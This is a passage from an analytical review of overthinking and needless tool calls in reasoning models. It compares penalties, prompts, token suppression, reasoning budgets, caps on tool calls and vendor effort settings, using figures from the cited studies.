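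Training a model to use tools can even improve its performance without them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, trained an 8-billion-parameter vision model to call specialist programs that locate objects, trace their outlines and estimate depth. They then rewrote its successful runs as plain chains of thought that included the tool results, and trained the model on both these and the original runs. On MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning, its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 84.6% with the tools and 73.8% without them. The training did not penalize tokens or tool calls. Because the tool calls supplied material for practicing reasoning, learning to use tools does not have to make a model offload its reasoning to them.

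### Does a penalty on one change the other?

If overthinking and over-searching share a cause, penalizing either tool calls or reasoning tokens should reduce both on easy questions. The experiments so far can't settle whether it does, because Zeng and colleagues counted calls but not reasoning tokens, and Wu and colleagues counted tokens in models that had no tools. OTC penalizes only the number of calls, so a model can reduce its penalty by thinking for longer. Its title, *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, suggests that reasoning should replace tool calls.

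The most direct evidence from training suggests that thinking and tool calls substitute for each other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) tracked the number of calls and the length of the text per turn as agents learned. Some agents thought briefly and called tools often. Others thought for longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded, and did better overall. The paper concludes that careful thinking leads to fewer and better calls. Failed calls could also explain the link, because an agent whose calls keep failing has to make more of them. Those extra calls are not necessarily over-searching, since the agent may still need the result.

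Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Trap* that strengthening a model's reasoning amplifies tool hallucination, in which the model makes unfounded tool calls. If training for reasoning alone makes such calls more common, then thinking and tool use share some cause. But tool hallucination isn't the same as over-searching, because a model could make more unfounded calls while making fewer searches for things it already knows.

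Few experiments penalize both reasoning tokens and tool calls in one reward. *CARE-PO* notes that researchers have studied control over reasoning tokens much more than control over tool calls. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) comes closest to a joint reward, training a model to coordinate tools and other models while balancing correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences. Such a reward could lower total cost through fewer calls, cheaper tools or shorter reasoning, so a lower total wouldn't show whether overthinking and over-searching change together. A clearer test would train the same model in four ways, with no penalty, a penalty on tokens, a penalty on calls and both, and report tokens and calls separately on easy questions.

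A joint penalty would also need to set how many tokens count as much as one call. Suppose a call lowers the reward by 0.05, as in Zeng and colleagues' reward, and counts as much as 500 generated tokens, as in Xie and colleagues' measure for searches. Each token then lowers the reward by 0.0001. The 514 unnecessary tokens that Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model wrote on an average GSM8K problem would lower it by 0.051, about as much as one needless call. An AIME solution of 8,000 tokens would lower it by 0.80, leaving only 0.20 of the reward for a right answer. Fixed penalties that are reasonable for easy questions would therefore discourage the long solutions that hard ones need, as the plain length penalty did, so a joint reward would have to lower both penalties as questions get harder.

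## Prompts, stopping rules and effort settings

Users can't change a finished model's training, but they can reword the request, interrupt the model while it is writing, or choose a setting that controls how much work it does. Most studies of these remedies, like the training experiments, address either thinking or searching. At least one company, however, designed its effort setting to change both.

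### Telling a model that it may decline

Xie and colleagues gave three prompts to six models with a search tool. The shortest prompt tells the model that the question may be unanswerable and that, if so, it should briefly explain why and reply "I don't know". A longer version adds five example questions, which pair the president in 2050 with the president in 2010 and the capital of the moon with the capital of France, and end with a question about the weather that names no place. The third prompt tells the model to classify the question as answerable or not before answering, and adds that a difficult question isn't an impossible one.

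The table gives averages over the six models. Its last row covers the test in which the researchers added documents to the search collection and left the prompt unchanged. The last column converts TPC into average resource use per question, measured in generated tokens.

| Remedy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | TPC | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
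| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 | 446 |
| Short warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 | 363 |
| Warning with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 | 388 |
| Classify first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 | 437 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 | 460 |

The prompts clearly improved abstention, while scores on answerable questions fell by less than two points. It is less clear that they reduced searching. The largest drop in TPC was 67%, from 828 to 270, for GPT-4o-mini with the version that included examples. The same prompt cut o4-mini's TPC by 22%.

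TPC also falls when a model gets more responses right without using fewer tokens. With the examples, Llama-3.3-70B's TPC fell from 751 to 730 although its token use per question, counting each search as 500 tokens, rose from 450 to 484. GPT-4o-mini's token use did fall sharply, from 494 to 182. Most of that reduction must come from fewer searches, because the model used only about 98 tokens per question without a search tool. The other five models averaged 436 tokens per question without these prompts, 430 with the examples and 454 with the classification step. Only the short warning reduced their token use much, by about 10%. In most cases, then, the prompts changed how the model answered more than how many tokens it used.

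That fits the wording of the prompts, none of which instructs the model to search less. They instruct it to consider whether the question has an answer, which doesn't help when the model can already answer it. Xie and colleagues don't report search counts for this experiment, so we can't tell whether o4-mini's saving came from fewer searches or shorter reasoning.

The benefit also depends on what share of questions are unanswerable. With the examples, the models gained 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lost 1.8 on answerable ones. These effects cancel out when about 12% of questions are unanswerable, and below that the prompt lowers overall accuracy. In OverSearchQA, half the questions are unanswerable. The measured gain may also be too high because the examples cover the same three kinds of unanswerable question that the benchmark tests.

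Adding documents barely helped and slightly raised the cost. GPT-4o-mini wrote the documents and was told not to quote any part of the question, which may have made them harder for the search tool to find. The researchers also added such documents for the answerable questions, where they were misleading. Accuracy on those questions fell by only half a point, which supports the researchers' suspicion that the models seldom saw the documents.

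### Removing the word "wait"

For thinking, the most direct intervention is to stop the model from writing the words that begin another check. Ding, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (June 2025). Before a model picks each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be picked. The researchers set the scores of eight expressions to minus infinity, so the model could never pick them. These were "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". The paper calls them thinking tokens, a much narrower term than reasoning tokens.

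The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the test sets were all mathematics.

| Test set | Accuracy, normal → suppressed | Tokens, normal → suppressed | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.2% → 77.7% | 3,760 → 2,547 | −32% |
| AMC | 55.4% → 57.2% | 5,812 → 3,956 | −32% |
| OlympiadBench | 43.0% → 43.8% | 5,992 → 4,081 | −32% |
| Minerva | 29.3% → 27.7% | 4,821 → 2,392 | −50% |
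| AIME 2024 | 21.8% → 20.1% | 7,410 → 5,694 | −23% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 7,277 → 5,053 | −31% |

Ding and colleagues report an average token saving of 30.6% and an accuracy gain of 0.1 points. But the six rows average to a saving of about 32% and an accuracy loss of about 0.6 points, with accuracy lower on four of the six sets. The loss is still small for about a third fewer tokens.

However, the test conditions favoured suppression. Responses could not exceed 8,192 tokens, and the normal model averaged 7,410 on AIME 2024, so it must often have run out of tokens before answering. The share of failures that the researchers blame on excessive reflection or a cut-off response fell from 86% to 37% with suppression. With a higher limit, the normal model might have finished more of its attempts, and the loss from suppression might have been larger.

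The researchers inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 tokens rose about 100-fold. If larger models behave the same way, each doubt makes the next more likely whether or not anything is wrong, which could help explain why QwQ-32B-Preview went on to thirteen solutions for 2 plus 3. The paper also found that wrong responses contained twice as many words like "wait" as right ones, but this is weaker evidence because hard problems produce both more doubt and more mistakes.

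Suppression applies whether or not a check is needed. On MATH500 it saved roughly 1,000 tokens per response at every difficulty level. In the same work, training the model to regulate these words saved 25% of tokens on MATH500 but only 8% on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose on both. A cruder method skipped the reasoning by starting the response with a statement that the thinking was finished. That lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 79.2% to 72.3%, so the model needed some of its reasoning even on the easiest of these sets.

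### Cutting reasoning off

The alternative is to let the model reason freely but limit how long it continues. ThoughtTerminator, by Pu and colleagues, first estimates how many tokens a question needs. A small model trained for this rates the question's difficulty on a ten-level scale, and the token budget is the average length of the shortest correct responses at that level. While the reasoning model writes, ThoughtTerminator inserts a message every 250 tokens, or halfway through the budget if that comes sooner, with the number of tokens used and remaining. It also checks for a final answer in the expected format and stops the model as soon as it finds one. If the budget runs out first, it forces the model to answer.

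The table shows the results for five reasoning models. Excess tokens are those beyond the shortest correct response that any tested model gave.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with | Excess tokens, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 80% → 79% | 3,698 → 693 |
| QwQ-32B | 94% → 80% | 11,248 → 1,021 |
| R1-trained, 1.5 billion | 50% → 80% | 4,262 → 882 |
| R1-trained, 7 billion | 73% → 81% | 4,001 → 948 |
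| R1-trained, 8 billion | 92% → 80% | 5,755 → 1,148 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that accuracy increases overall, but it fell for three of the five models, including a 14-point drop for QwQ-32B. All five scored between 79% and 81% with the budgets, compared with 50% to 94% without them. This narrow range suggests that accuracy depended more on the budget than on the model's ability. That could happen because the budgets come from the shortest correct responses, some of which are lucky guesses, so a model that needs a longer response has to answer too soon.

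The paper's other main score, Pass@10, hides such losses. As usually defined, it counts a question as solved if any of ten attempts is right. A model that is right 30% of the time on each attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, so shortening a model's reasoning can make it much less reliable while hardly changing its Pass@10.

The evidence is better for easy questions. On the maths questions of DUMB500, all the models wasted fewer tokens, and their Pass@10 stayed about the same or improved. The reminders contributed to this. Pu and colleagues compared them, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a bare cutoff that forces an answer at the deadline without warning. With reminders, the model scored 18% higher on the DUMB500 maths questions and 6% higher on MATH500, but about the same on science questions and logic puzzles. A small model can evidently be partway through a simple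 calculation at the cutoff, and a warning gives it time to finish.

A stopping rule can also depend on whether the answer is still changing. Caldarella and colleagues had models that reason about images give an answer after every line of reasoning, and stopped them once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines. Waiting for five unchanged answers shortened the reasoning from 17.2 lines to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two shortened it to 5.1 lines and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. Neither rule requires knowing the correct answer, so both could be used in deployment.

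The paper also reports that the five-line rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% of questions to 18.4%. The 18.4% figure can't be right if the rule only shortened the same chains. Without the rule, the models finished correctly on 66.5% of questions and lost a correct answer on another 10.1%, so they reached the correct answer at some point on 76.6%. If 64.3% were still correct when stopped, at most 12.3% could have been correct and then lost. The runs may have used new chains or different scoring. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the 18.4% figure, and the drop shows that some chains would have recovered from a repeated wrong answer.

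### Limiting tool calls

Each of these methods has a counterpart for tool use. The counterpart of suppressing "wait" would be suppressing the token that opens a tool call. A token budget corresponds to a cap on calls, and a reminder of remaining tokens to a reminder of remaining calls. The rule that stops reasoning when the answer repeats would stop the search when a new result leaves the answer unchanged.

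Suppressing search calls is likely to work less well than suppressing "wait", because a model can still check its work in other words but has no other way to find a fact it lacks. Blocking search calls completely amounts to removing the tool, and without search the models tested by Xie and colleagues did much worse on answerable questions. The closest successful equivalent is the opening sentence about tool use in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, which worked only because a probe judged each task separately.

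Tool calls also come in fewer and larger units than reasoning steps. In a long chain of thought, a stopping rule can wait for the answer to repeat and still avoid most of the excess. When a model searches unnecessarily on an easy question, it often makes only one call, so a rule that compares answers before and after the search acts too late to prevent it. A cap of one call would still allow that search, and a cap of zero would also block the calls that other questions need.

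A cap on tool calls would help with models that call repeatedly. ReTool-32B averaged 3.09 Python calls on grade-school problems it could usually solve unaided, so a cap of one would have removed at least two-thirds of those calls. It would have made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, which averaged 0.10 calls. But Zeng and colleagues didn't test caps on these problems, so the effect on ReTool-32B's accuracy is unknown.

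The best test of a search cap is still the one by Xie and colleagues on o4-mini, in which searches beyond the first few increased token use without improving accuracy. The test doesn't separate questions by whether the model already knew the answer. It also shows that the number of searches is a poor guide to token use. With a limit of one search, o4-mini used the equivalent of about 2,110 generated tokens per question, counting each search as 500. In the study's main experiment, with a limit of ten, it used about 620. The capped test used OpenAI's built-in search tool, while the main experiment returned three short passages per search. The model used about 414 tokens without any tool, so after subtracting those and the 500 for the search, the remaining 1,200 or so must come from reading longer results or reasoning about them. Shortening search results might therefore save more tokens than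 limiting searches.

### What effort settings control

Companies give their effort settings similar names, but the settings don't all cover the same behaviour.

Anthropic states that effort affects every token in a Claude model's response, including thinking, answer text, and tool calls with their inputs. It therefore works even when thinking is off. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 use medium effort by default, and most other Claude models use high. In a course for users, Anthropic explains that at higher effort Claude thinks longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort also affects how many files the model reads and how far it goes through a task before consulting the user.

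According to the same guide, Claude at low effort tends to ask for more context instead of spending tokens working something out. That could help with questions that omit necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the right response is to ask whether the user means the country or the state. OpenAI's o4-mini showed at most a slight trend in this direction on OverSearchQA.

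The effort setting is an instruction, not a limit. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes it as "soft guidance" on how willing the model should be to think and how deeply, and advises users who want less thinking to lower the effort before changing the prompt. An earlier edition of Anthropic's guidance stated that at high effort Claude almost always thinks, while at lower levels it may skip thinking on simpler problems, which still requires the model to recognise which problems are simple.

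Anthropic also discloses that its software writes the effort value into the prompt. The model reads the value along with the question, so training must have taught it what the levels mean. Servers can reuse their earlier processing of a conversation as long as the text stays the same, so changing the effort between requests prevents that reuse. Xie and colleagues count four input tokens as one generated token, so processing a 20,000-token conversation again would be equivalent to generating 5,000 tokens. Lowering the effort for one easy question in a long conversation could therefore add more processing than it saves.

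OpenAI names its effort setting for reasoning but also connects it with tool use. It recommends "none", the lowest level, for tasks that need a fast response and don't benefit from reasoning or chains of tool calls. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol use medium by default. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends for the most demanding work, doesn't accept "none", so users can't always turn reasoning off. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it.

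OpenAI's guidance for earlier models concentrates on token use. The company claimed that GPT-5.1 used far fewer tokens on easy inputs than GPT-5. For GPT-5.6, which had six effort levels from "none" to "max", it advised developers moving from GPT-5.5 to test their existing setting and the one below it, because the newer model could often match the older one's quality with fewer tokens. This advice is sensible for anyone worried about overthinking, but it leaves the measurement to developers, and an average over a whole workload can hide wasted tokens on easy problems.

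When Anthropic released Claude 4.6, Mühlbacher wrote a comparison of the effort settings on FutureSearch's website from a user's point of view. In Mühlbacher's account, OpenAI's and Google's settings mainly limit how much a model thinks, while Claude's also changes how many tool calls the model makes, how thoroughly it compares results and whether it follows standing instructions from the developer. The last effect makes call counts harder to interpret. For example, one of the prompts that Su and colleagues used told models to verify every calculation with Python. If low effort made a model ignore such an instruction, it would make fewer calls without judging any better when a calculation needs checking.

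Measurements that cover both behaviours at several settings are hard to find. Neither the o4-mini comparison nor *CLASHarness* reports how many unnecessary calls a user avoids by lowering the effort on an easy question.

Anthropic also offers a budget for a whole task. Docker, whose software runs agents on Claude and other models, describes it as a cap on the combined tokens for thinking, tool calls and output. Tokens used for reasoning are therefore no longer available for tool calls. The cap would probably restrain thinking more than searching. A search request may take a few dozen tokens and a chain of thought several thousand, so unless the budget also counts the search results, a model could make many needless searches before reaching the cap.

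### One setting over two behaviours

According to Anthropic, lowering Claude's effort setting should reduce both thinking and tool calls. If overthinking and over-searching share a cause, a single control could reduce both. But a company can also train a model to respond this way even if the causes differ.

Suppose a model has separately learned to check its work repeatedly, from competition maths, and to search needlessly, from questions about obscure facts. The company then trains the model further, subtracting from the reward for each token and each tool call whenever the prompt contains the word "low". The model will learn to check and search less at low effort. Under the stopping rule, it responds to "low" as if each token and call carried a larger penalty, which discourages every unnecessary step regardless of how the model acquired it.

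The effort setting is therefore better evidence about remedies than about causes. If Anthropic's description is accurate, one control can reduce both behaviours, which the training experiments couldn't show because they used separate penalties. It is uncertain whether the setting mainly cuts unnecessary steps. Nearly everything o4-mini cut at low effort on OverSearchQA was excess, but on tasks that need many searches, the same reduction might remove useful ones.

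A control trained on only one behaviour would give better evidence about the cause. If Mühlbacher is right that OpenAI's setting mainly limits thinking, any change in needless searches between its levels would be a side effect of thinking less. Fewer needless searches at low effort would support a common cause, while more would support the idea that the model substitutes searching for thinking.

Claude's effort setting also works with thinking turned off, which allows a related experiment. A researcher could give the model easy questions and a search tool, then vary only the effort, first with thinking off and then with it on. If the number of searches changed even with thinking off, the setting would be acting on tool calls directly. If it changed only with thinking on, the needless searches would depend on the reasoning before them.
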